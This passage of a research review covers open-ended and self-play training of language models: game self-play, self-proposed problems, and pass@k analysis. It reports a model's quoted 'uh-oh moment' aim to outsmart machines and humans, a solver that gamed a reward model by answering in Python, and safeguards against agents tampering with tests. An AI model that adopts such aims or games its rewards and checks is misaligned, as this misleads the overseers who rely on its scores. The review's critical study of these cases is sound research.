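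"Open-ended", like "unanticipated", describes a system relative to an observer, so the same system can be open-ended to one observer and not to another. Someone who already knew perfect play in Go would never find AlphaZero's policies novel, and an average player would at some point stop being able to learn from them.

The definition also sets no minimum amount of novelty. Errors of 20%, 30%, 35%, 37.5% and so on would satisfy the first condition because they keep rising, even though each increase is half the previous one and the error never reaches 40%.

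### Does superhuman AI require it?

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman intelligence requires open-endedness. A superhuman system can by definition do a wide range of tasks better than any human, so it must produce solutions that are new to people, and people must be able to learn from those solutions to benefit from them. A model trained on a fixed dataset cannot keep producing such solutions, because an observer who has learned the data will no longer be surprised by the model's output. A larger dataset is also unlikely to teach the skill of discovery, because people seldom record the failed attempts and revisions that lead to an invention. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system must instead gather its own evidence, as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, testing them and building on the results. They expect language models to help by steering the search towards things people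 care about.

The argument about fixed data is sound, but it now covers only part of how developers train language models, since reinforcement learning produces new data from the model's own attempts. The step from superhuman ability to open-endedness is weaker. A system could surpass people at every task they care about and then stop improving. Surprising them until then requires only finite open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues similarly accept that a system that generates AI automatically, if built to pass a Turing test, need not produce anything new afterwards.

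Their definition also implies that a system is no longer open-ended for humans once they can't understand what it produces. They therefore treat keeping people informed as part of the technical problem, while *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* emphasizes the risks to predictability and control.

### Measuring it

Hughes and colleagues suggest testing open-endedness directly by asking people to predict a system's next products and tracking their errors. They also suggest using language models as judges. Most experiments count tasks instead. Enhanced POET uses a metric called ANNECS, which counts the new environments solved. Faldor and colleagues also require a language model to rate each task as interesting compared with those already solved.

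On this stricter count, OMNI-EPIC has the strongest measured result of the systems described here. Over five runs with training, it scored significantly higher than versions without the archive or without the instructions to seek interesting tasks, and the count was still rising when the runs ended. Faldor and colleagues write that OMNI-EPIC did not stagnate "for as long as we could afford to run it", but the runs were fairly short. The one with 16 successes trained robots on only 22 tasks. The measure also favours OMNI-EPIC somewhat, because a language model both selects the tasks for interest and helps score them.

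No system has been shown to continue indefinitely, and no finite run could show this. AdA levelled off, and Hughes and colleagues expect POET to do the same. But levelling off doesn't prove that a system has stopped for good, since box surfing appeared after a long gap.

Much of the novelty may also be superficial. Faldor and colleagues measured variety by converting each task's text and code into a point on a map and counting the grid squares the points filled. OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more squares than its reduced versions, but *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) warns that distance between such points can reflect surface differences rather than new ideas. *GENIE* (2026) finds that existing measures of novelty often respond to wording or irrelevant properties.

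The number of new ideas also depends on how finely one distinguishes them. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) uses two standards to count the new ideas of AI agents that modify an experiment. If an agent changes a setting to 0.02 and later to 0.03, both changes count as new ideas under the finer standard, but only the first counts under the coarser one.

Another objection is that the model learned what counts as interesting from human text, so it may keep proposing variations on existing human ideas. Faldor and colleagues cannot rule out that OMNI-EPIC's environments resemble some in the model's training data, although they searched online and found no identical ones. They reply that familiar tasks would still be useful for training. They also suggest that a growing archive could lead the model beyond human examples, but they have not yet tested this.

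Hughes and colleagues see human taste as mostly an advantage, because it keeps the search away from useless novelties. But it could also exclude tasks that help an agent for reasons no person would guess. A judge looking for interesting ways to improve walking on flat ground might never have suggested the stumps that helped POET's walker.

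## Language models playing games against themselves

In OMNI-EPIC, a language model wrote the tests of success, and these were sometimes wrong. In a board or card game, by contrast, the rules determine who won, and a copy of the learner can serve as an opponent of similar strength. Several groups have therefore trained language models by self-play on small text games, hoping that the reasoning learned in the games will also help the models with mathematics and science.

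An early example was *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), known as SPAG. A small model, LLaMA-2-7B, imitated GPT-4 and then played itself at Adversarial Taboo, a word game in which one player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word.

### One training step in SPIRAL

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) used three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn Poker, the deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip, and the higher card wins unless somebody folds. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade goods that they value differently, and the one whose holdings gain more value wins.

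A training step works as follows:

1. The program picks a game and shows the model the position in words, along with the role it is playing.
2. The model writes out its reasoning, then a move. The program reads the move and updates the game.
3. The same model, with the same weights, sees the new position and plays the other role. The two roles alternate until the game ends.
4. The winner's turns get a return of +1 and the loser's −1. A draw gives both 0.
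5. The program subtracts the average return for that role in that game. Training then raises the probability of every token in turns with a positive advantage, including the reasoning, and lowers it in turns with a negative one.

Training favours a line of reasoning only if the player that wrote it tends to win, because the reward does not measure the quality of the reasoning.

### Why each role needs its own average

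Suppose the first player wins 80% of games and the second player wins the rest. The first player's average return is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and the second player's is −0.6. If the first player makes a poor move that cuts its chance of winning to 60%, its average return is still +0.2, so training on the raw results tends to reinforce the mistake. If the second player makes a clever reply that raises its chance of winning to 40%, its average return is still −0.2, so training tends to discourage the reply.

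Over enough games these errors cancel out, because better moves are reinforced more strongly and the probabilities must add up to 1. But each step in SPIRAL uses only 128 samples, so the noise matters. A single average for both roles would not help, since the winner's +1 and the loser's −1 always average to zero.

Role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE) keeps a separate running average, b, for each role in each game. When a game ends with return R for that role, b becomes 0.95b + 0.05R, and the advantage is R − b. The last 20 games make up nearly two-thirds of the weight in b. The table shows the average push in the example once the running averages have settled at +0.6 and −0.6.

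| Play | Chance of winning | Raw return | Advantage with RAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, typical move | 80% | +0.6 | 0 |
| First player, poor move | 60% | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Second player, typical move | 20% | −0.6 | 0 |
| Second player, clever reply | 40% | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The averages have to be updated continually because each role's chance of winning changes. In SPIRAL, the first player won 43% of games at the start of training and 62% at the end.

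When Liu and colleagues removed RAE, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it sometimes answered only "bet". Its average score on maths problems fell from 35% to 12%. They call this "thinking collapse" and attribute it to noisy updates.

### Results on reasoning benchmarks

They tested the models on eight benchmarks unrelated to the games. Six contained maths problems, one (GPQA-Diamond) had graduate-level science questions, and one (MMLU-Pro) covered many academic subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning game records. The "expert" in these records was a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, playing against itself. The table gives average scores as percentages. The first four models are the main ones, and the last had already learned to write long chains of reasoning.

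| Model | Before training | After imitating 25,000 games | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The reported gain of "up to 10%" is in percentage points and comes from the two Qwen base models. Self-play had a higher average than imitation for every model, although imitation did better on two maths benchmarks for Llama. Imitating 52,000 games instead of 25,000 made almost no difference.

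The SPIRAL paper reports three training runs for Qwen3-4B-Base, each with a different random seed. SPIRAL averaged 44.5 ± 0.5 and imitation 39.6 ± 0.4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives no such ranges for the other models, so the gains of one or two points on the last two are harder to trust.

Training only on Kuhn Poker, which uses just three cards, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 maths problems raised the same model's score to 46.0, and adding SPIRAL training afterwards raised it to 48.1.

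Part of the gain may come from learning to state legal moves clearly, rather than from better strategy. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash than a player choosing moves at random did. Its self-play games lasted 1.7 moves on average, presumably because it often made an illegal move or failed to state one clearly. After training, it won 47% of games against Gemini on the three training games, up from 18%. The developer's ordinary instruction-tuned version won 49% without this training.

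A base model that learns to follow instructions and finish its answers properly could improve on many benchmarks at once. This would also help to explain why SPIRAL did less for models that already had such training. (Whether self-play adds ability or draws out what pretraining gave is a separate question, which benchmark averages cannot settle.)

### Training against opponents that never change

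To test whether the opponent has to improve, Liu and colleagues also trained the 4B model against three fixed opponents: a player that moved at random, Mistral Small 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Training against the random player collapsed. The model averaged 29.6 on the benchmarks after training on Kuhn Poker against Mistral, and 33.4 after training on it against Gemini. Both scores are below the untrained model's 34.0, while self-play on the same game gave 43.4.

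The model did learn to beat Gemini, with its win rate rising from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. A self-play model, by contrast, won 51–52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate as a sign that the model was exploiting Gemini's habits, but any successful learner would show the same rise. A self-play score near 50% is equally compatible with cycling through strategies without improving, so the benchmark scores are better evidence.

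In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with stronger fixed opponents. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a search program became better at tic-tac-toe than one trained by self-play, but worse at Connect Four and at the cooperative card game Hanabi. A model trained on Kuhn Poker against an equilibrium player still played Kuhn Poker fairly well but scored zero in all five other games, losing every game of tic-tac-toe.

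The equilibrium player is a particularly poor training opponent because the learner's options all earn nearly the same average reward against it, as they do against the goalkeeper at equilibrium in the penalty-kick game. In Kuhn Poker, it still punishes obvious blunders, but once the learner avoids those, most of the remaining variation in the learner's reward comes from luck.

In these experiments, self-play worked better than training against any of the single opponents tried. The results do not show how much of the benefit came from the opponent adapting and how much from its variety. Training against a large pool of fixed players, or against old versions of the model as in the sumo experiments, would help separate the two.

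### What might carry over from poker to maths

A player holding a jack in Kuhn Poker and facing a bet can reason that folding loses one chip and calling loses two, since a jack never wins. This involves listing the cases and comparing expected values, which are also useful in maths. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for recurring patterns in 290 records of Kuhn Poker games and 46,792 maths solutions. It found three, and the table shows how often it found each one late in training.

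| Pattern | Poker games | Maths solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising regularities | 35% | 45% |

Many maths problems call for working through cases, so the two similar percentages in the first row do not show that the habit moved from one activity to the other, which the paper describes as near-perfect transfer. The patterns became more common in the games as training went on, while maths scores rose from 31.2 to 39.6. This fits the paper's explanation, but also many others. Training on tic-tac-toe alone, which has no hidden cards or dice, still raised the benchmark average from 34.0 to 41.3, so expected values cannot be the whole explanation.

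In one of the paper's examples, a better-organised answer is still wrong. The problem asks for three cosmic ages, each rounded to the nearest power of ten. An early version of the model did not separate them, while the final version set out three separate cases. Its third answer was right, but its first two were 20 minutes and 400,000 years, which are not powers of ten.

The paper also argues that each game teaches its own skills. In Pig Dice, a game about when to stop rolling, the poker-trained model won 92% of games against models trained on the other two games, and the negotiation-trained model won 1%. But all three models won between 97% and 99% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the gap may reflect how they play each other more than a general understanding of probability.

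### Adding cooperation

MARSHAL, first posted as MARS and presented at ICLR 2026, replaced negotiation with a tiny version of Hanabi. The deck has eight cards in two colours, and both players get a point for each card either player plays correctly, up to four.

Hanabi gives rewards during the game, so a training method can credit individual turns. Suppose a player's three turns earn 1, 0 and 1 points. A method that credits the whole game would give every turn a return of 2. MARSHAL counts only the points from each turn onwards, so the three returns are 2, 1 and 1. It then subtracts the average for that player's role. When Yuan and colleagues used SPIRAL's estimator on their games, the normalised score on the small version of Hanabi fell from 54 to 25, while the Kuhn Poker score hardly changed. They also found that separate averages for the two roles mattered less in Hanabi, where both players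 typically get similar returns.

The main test was whether the trained model would work better as part of a group in two existing systems. In MAD, copies of a model debate a question before a judge, and in AutoGen, an assistant works on a problem with an agent that stands in for the user. The table gives average scores on seven maths and question-answering benchmarks.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL (all three games) |
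|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Debate (MAD) | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| Cooperation (AutoGen) | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

MARSHAL had the best results in both multi-agent systems, but SPIRAL did better when the model worked alone. MARSHAL's largest single gain was 10 points on AIME, a maths competition, in AutoGen. That is 20 correct answers out of only 30, instead of 17. The 7.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond in debates is 15 more correct answers out of 198. The benchmark results have no error bars, although an 8-billion-parameter model also improved in both systems, by 2.6 and 3.9 points.

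Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for cooperation, but the evidence is mixed. Leaving the cooperative game Hanabi out of training lowered the AutoGen average from 82.2 to 80.3, which fits their conclusion. However, a model trained only on Kuhn Poker, a competitive game, scored 81.5 in AutoGen, the same as one trained only on Hanabi.

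The evidence that agents paid more attention to one another is somewhat better. In an analysis of failed debates on GPQA-Diamond, problems between agents became 11.5 percentage points less common after training, mainly because fewer agents ignored the other side's arguments or drifted off the task. In one AutoGen conversation, the trained model wrote in its reasoning that its partner had answered without sending the usual closing signal and might be unsure. It had reasoned similarly about a teammate's hints in Hanabi.

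### Having a model write the games

Models soon run out of things to learn from a few small games. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, and a model learns nothing when every game is a draw. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on SPIRAL's three games, and draws rose from roughly 7–13% of games early in training to 25–31% by the end.

Their remedy, published in October 2026, is to have a language model write more games. The model works within three templates, for placing pieces on a grid, betting on cards and trading goods. Fixed code deals the cards, hides private information and assigns the rewards, while the model writes the rules that make each game different. In one game, a player who completes a line loses. In another, players bet on whose cards come closest to a target sum without going over. The model proposed 80 games, of which 26 entered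 the collection. Changing the rules, board sizes and notation of these games and SPIRAL's three produced a total of 336 variants.

A faulty game could reward the wrong player, so a second model from a different family writes its own version of each game from the description. A program then plays the same moves in both versions and rejects the game if the results differ. When Li and colleagues planted 30 faulty games, their tests caught all of them. Only comparing the two versions caught games in which the winner and loser had been swapped throughout.

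RAE works less well with so many variants because the model rarely plays any one often enough for a reliable average. GameSmith's estimator, CRAB, combines the average from other plays of the same game in the current batch with a prediction based on the game's rules, its size and the player's role. If the other four plays averaged +0.5 for the first player and the prediction is +0.1, CRAB weights them equally and starts from +0.3. It then adjusts for how good the current position looks.

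During training, the model first imitates Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself, then begins its own self-play. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks. The last column shows scores for models that imitated Qwen3-32B on ordinary reasoning problems instead of games and did no self-play.

| Model | Before training | After imitation on games | After self-play | Imitation on other problems |
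|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 | 67.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 53.7 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation added 17.0 points and self-play 2.4. The teacher's written reasoning was essential, because a model that learned only the moves fell to 28.8. Games were a better source of reasoning than ordinary problems for three of the four models, but Mistral-Nemo did better with ordinary problems.

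Variety also helped at the imitation stage. With the number of game records held fixed, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the average for Qwen3-4B-Base from 59.1 to 63.5. Beyond about 1,000 records, adding more from the same games made little difference.

Interpreting the gains from self-play, which range from 0.3 to 2.8 points, requires more caution. They come from selected checkpoints, while the imitation scores come from the end of training, and the main comparison has no error bars. If seven equally good checkpoints varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would typically score about 0.7 points above their average. That would more than explain the result for GLM-4. It is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored above its starting point at every checkpoint tested.

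Across the three projects, self-play on games produced large gains only in base models that had not yet learned to reason from a teacher model or through instruction tuning. The best-supported gain was SPIRAL's 10 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, which held across three seeds. The models ranged from 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about frontier models, which start with much stronger reasoning and have less to gain from learning simple games such as tic-tac-toe.

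## Language models setting problems for themselves

A language model can also write its own training problems. A proposer writes the problems and a solver learns by attempting them, with one model often playing both roles. The proposer does the job that level generators do for maze-solving agents, but written problems, unlike mazes, usually lack a built-in test of success. These systems therefore need a way to decide which answers are right, and how well they work depends largely on how they do this.

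### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a program executor as the check. The proposer looks at a few of its earlier tasks, then writes a new Python program and an input for it. The executor runs the program twice and records the output. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on the two runs.

Each program can supply three kinds of task. The table uses a program that squares a number, with 3 as the input and 9 as the output.

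| Task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and 3 | The output | The answer equals 9 |
| Abduction | The program and 9 | An input | The program returns 9 for it, so −3 also passes |
| Induction | Some inputs and outputs, with a short description | A program | It gives the right outputs for hidden examples |

The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward for a valid task rises as the solver's success rate falls, but it is zero if the solver always or never succeeds. The same model plays both roles, and training updates it on both together. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a function that returns its input.

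They tested the results on human-written coding and maths problems. The table gives the average of the two scores.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |

Absolute Zero's 7B coder model scored 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 of them. But that model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from the same starting point. Its top score therefore depended partly on starting with a model already trained on a great deal of human code.

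Absolute Zero's coder practised only on code, but its maths score rose by 15.2 points, from 23.9 to 39.1. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with six models trained on human-written coding problems, whose maths scores rose by 0.65 points on average. Four of those six started from an instruction-tuned version that already scored 37.0 in maths, so the contrast is less striking than it looks.

Training the proposer made only a small difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and relied on prompting for the proposer, the ordinary 7B model scored 45.4 instead of 46.8. Hiding the earlier tasks from the proposer had a larger effect, lowering the score to 43.8.

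### R-Zero

Most subjects have no equivalent of a program executor. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) replaced the executor with a vote. They trained one copy of a model as the proposer (which they call the Challenger) and another as the solver. For each maths question, the solver writes ten answers, and the most common one is treated as correct during training and called the "pseudo-label".

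In each round, the proposer first trains for five steps against a frozen solver, earning the highest reward for questions on which half of the solver's answers agree. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver trains on these for 15 steps, earning 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

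The *R-Zero* project page gives average maths scores after each round.

| Stage | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Solver trained on an untrained proposer's questions | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

Training the proposer clearly helped here, at least for the smaller model. About four-fifths of the total gain came in the first round.

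### Which problems each reward favours

Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, and no reward when p is 0 or 1. R-Zero gives a reward of 1 − 2|q − ½|, where q is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, and then subtracts a penalty for repetitive questions. The table leaves out that penalty.

| Rate (p or q) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
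|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero rewards the proposer most for problems that the solver solves only rarely. If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875. R-Zero gives its highest reward when the solver's attempts split evenly between success and failure. This is also the success rate p at which p(1 − p), the learnability score used for mazes, is highest.

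The two columns measure different things, however. R-Zero has no access to the true success rate. A question that the solver always gets wrong earns nothing if the ten answers are identical, but earns the full reward if five of them agree. (The first row is only theoretical for R-Zero, since one of ten answers must always be the most common.)

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared the rewards from Absolute Zero and R-Zero within its own system, which takes its answers from documents. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's, and 44.9 with SPICE's own, which also peaks at a 50% success rate but falls off more gently near the peak. Absolute Zero's reward may have scored lowest because a low success rate can mean that the reference answer is wrong. An executor makes that unlikely, but a model reading a document can easily make a mistake.

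### Documents, software tests and reward models

In SPICE, one model plays both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage, so the proposer has information the solver lacks.

The questions became harder during training. An early proposer, given a passage about the solar system, asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. A later proposer described an alien moon and star that produce perfect eclipses and asked for the distance to the star, which requires working with ratios. A frozen solver answered 55% of the early proposer's questions correctly but only 35% of the later proposer's.

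SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on 11 maths and general reasoning benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9, while R-Zero reached 39.5 and Absolute Zero 40.7. Without documents, SPICE reached only 40.7, which is good evidence that the documents help. The exact margins over other methods deserve some caution because, for one of the four models, OctoThinker-8B, SPICE's score is identical to the best rival's on 7 of the 11 benchmarks, which is odd for separately trained models.

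Software offers a stronger check. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one 32-billion-parameter model plant bugs in real code and repair them. The model receives a project with no instructions for testing it. In the proposer's role, it has to:

1. work out how to run the project's tests;
2. write a change that breaks some of them;
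3. weaken the tests so that they no longer reveal the bug.

A program then confirms that the tests passed before the change and failed after it, and that every changed file contributes to the bug. The solver receives the broken code and the test changes that would expose the bug. It succeeds if all the relevant tests pass. Wei and colleagues restore the original test files before scoring and delete the project's version history, because an agent could otherwise tamper with the tests or look up the old code.

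The model trained on bugs it had created itself in code written by people. It gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems, and stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written bug reports and tests for the same projects.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, from Meta, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to open-ended instructions, which may have no right answer. They scored responses with a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. They trained the solver to raise this score and the proposer to lower it. They also trained both roles to raise a second score, which the original model gave for the quality of each exchange.

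After self-play training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct beat its original version in 40.6% of comparisons. This is an improvement because ties count separately, and the original would win only about a third of comparisons with itself. A version trained on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%, so the self-play model did about as well without that data, although it still depended on a reward model built from other data.

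### How the loop breaks

When a model is trained to agree with the majority of its own answers, a wrong majority makes the mistake more common. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which each question has one correct and one incorrect answer. In that case, the model ends up always right on a question if it starts out answering correctly more than half the time, and always wrong if it starts out below half.

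R-Zero's proposer makes this worse by seeking out questions the solver is unsure about. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 200 questions from each round and found that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. A separate check with Gemini gave lower figures, falling from 71% in the first round to 49% in the third.

Performance eventually fell too. The 4B model's score dropped from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth round, though it was still higher than at the start. A 0.6B model peaked after the first round and began to decline when 71% of its labels were correct. The 4B model kept improving until about half of its labels were wrong, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on its own output also makes a model less varied and amplifies its biases.

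Using one model to both set and solve problems made R-Zero less stable. The combined model's score peaked at 47.3 in the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, with only 34% of its labels correct. Absolute Zero also uses one model, but it checks answers by running code, so the checks don't repeat the model's mistakes.

R-Zero can reward the proposer for an ambiguous question as if it were a difficult one, and its filter cannot tell the two apart. Suppose the proposer asks for the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20, which has no single answer. If the solver answers 25 half the time, assuming a square, and gives various other areas the rest of the time, the proposer receives the maximum reward and the filter keeps the question. The filter does remove questions that produce ten scattered answers, and R-Zero's maths score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 without it.

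Language Self-Play had a similar problem. In some runs the exchanges degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that was useful, because the reward model scored such answers highly. Kuba and colleagues report that adding a quality score let training continue more or less indefinitely. But the original model supplies that score, so the solver could learn to exploit it too.

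Proposers also tend to generate similar questions. R-Zero groups similar questions and penalises each one by its group's share of the batch, so 32 near-copies in a batch of 128 would each be penalised 0.25. Removing this penalty lowered the maths score to 45.8, a bigger drop than removing the filter caused. But R-Zero measures similarity by shared wording, so it may miss repeated problems that are worded differently.

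Wei and colleagues found that a proposer told only to introduce bugs mostly made trivial changes to a single line, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes worked better. Rewarding it based on how often the solver succeeded made almost no difference. They suggest that a single noisy number gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug difficult. Here, human knowledge of what makes a bug useful helped more than the automatic curriculum.

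Training scores are a poor guide to any of these failures. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero, the solver's accuracy drops sharply whenever a new batch of questions arrives. The paper attributes the drops to harder questions, but worse labels could produce the same pattern.

### Getting the check from somewhere else

Co-RL, published in August 2026, trains two separate models on each other's answers. Each model answers a question 12 times, and its majority answer becomes the label for the other model.

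In the simplified analysis, both models end up right on a question if their starting chances of being right add up to more than 100%. If one starts at 90% and the other at 20%, both become always right, although the weaker model would have become always wrong on its own. But pairing models that start at 60% and 30% makes both wrong, even though the first would have reached the right answer alone. Co-RL therefore needs models that are fairly good overall and make different mistakes.

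Yang and colleagues paired Qwen models with Llama models and gave one of each pair reworded questions. Average scores on seven benchmarks rose by between 3.0 and 7.9 points. Pairs from different families disagreed more than pairs from the same family, and pairs that disagreed more tended to gain more. When the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama models instead trained on their own votes, they collapsed late in training and finished about 22 points behind on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

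Co-RL outscored training with the correct answers for all four models by 0.4 to 1.9 points, though differences this small may not mean much. Co-RL's questions came from an existing human-written collection, so Yang and colleagues have shown a way to get better labels but have not tested it with a proposer that can write ambiguous questions.

Other work changes how a single model's answers are turned into a label. *CoRE* (2026) gives more weight to answers whose reasoning supports one another, so a coherent minority can outvote a scattered or less confident majority. Across seven models and five benchmarks, it gained 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for ordinary voting. It fails mostly where the model is barely competent and improvement would be most useful.

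Several projects change the proposer's reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus for questions on which variants of the solver disagree, though an ambiguous question could also cause disagreement. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies models that use tools to examine images, argues that the reward should depend on whether a tool would help, while R-Zero's reward measures only how uncertain the solver is.

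A different remedy is to connect the loop to something outside the model, as SPICE does with documents. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver both use a search engine. *Agent0* gives its agents tools, on the grounds that earlier loops could not go beyond what the model could already do.

The largest of these experiments, the bug-repair one presented at the ICML conference in 2026, used a model with 32 billion parameters and had one of the strictest checks. The evidence is mixed on whether bigger models benefit more. Absolute Zero's gains grew from 5.7 points at 3B to 13.2 at 14B, and R-Zero's larger models took longer to decline. But both R-Zero and SPICE improved Qwen3-8B-Base less than Qwen3-4B-Base, perhaps because the larger model had less room to improve.

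### The "uh-oh moment"

A good check on answers does not control what a model writes while inventing problems. At step 132 of Absolute Zero's training, the Llama-3.1-8B model wrote, while planning a new task, that it should design a ludicrously convoluted function and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment" and cited it as a reason for human oversight of such systems.

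Llama's instructions were to write a program whose output would be hard to work out, and they described the task as an I.Q. test for a "test subject". Much of the passage exaggerates that assignment, though nobody had asked the model to compare machines with humans or to outsmart either. Llama had also learned from a vast amount of human text, which contains plenty of talk about machines outsmarting people.

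Zhao and colleagues mention several worrying passages from this model but print only one and don't give a count. At 192 proposals per step, the model would have written about 25,000 proposals by then. One strange passage among so many is weak evidence that training gave the model a new aim, and the model does nothing in the transcript beyond writing a puzzle. A better test would be to give the model the same instructions thousands of times before and after training and count how often such passages appear.

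## Whether self-play adds ability or draws out what pretraining gave

A language model that scores higher in maths after playing poker against itself may have learned to reason better, or it may only have become more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. If training draws out existing ability, the untrained model should occasionally solve the same problems, and the gain should depend heavily on what that model learned in pretraining, though even a poor reward might be enough to produce it. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the untrained one fails however often it tries, and the gain should require a reward that gives real information about success.

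### Pass@k

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

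| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model scores four times as high as the base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model nearly matches it when each gets eight, and scores higher when each gets more.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using maths, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. With a 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva, a maths benchmark, the base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of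 training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses become more likely as k grows, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, with valid reasoning at least once for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming problems, where a program that passes the tests is much harder to guess. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its base model even at large k, so the test can detect new ability.

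Learning to choose among known methods can produce very large gains. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model an invented arithmetic with two kinds of problem, one suited to working forwards and the other to working backwards. During reinforcement learning, models that had learned only one direction levelled off at about 50–60% on harder problems. A model that had learned both, and at first chose between them at random, reached at least 95%, mainly by learning when to use each. No new method appeared in any run. This is probably the best evidence that training can draw out existing ability, because anyone looking only at the scores would have thought the model had learned something new.

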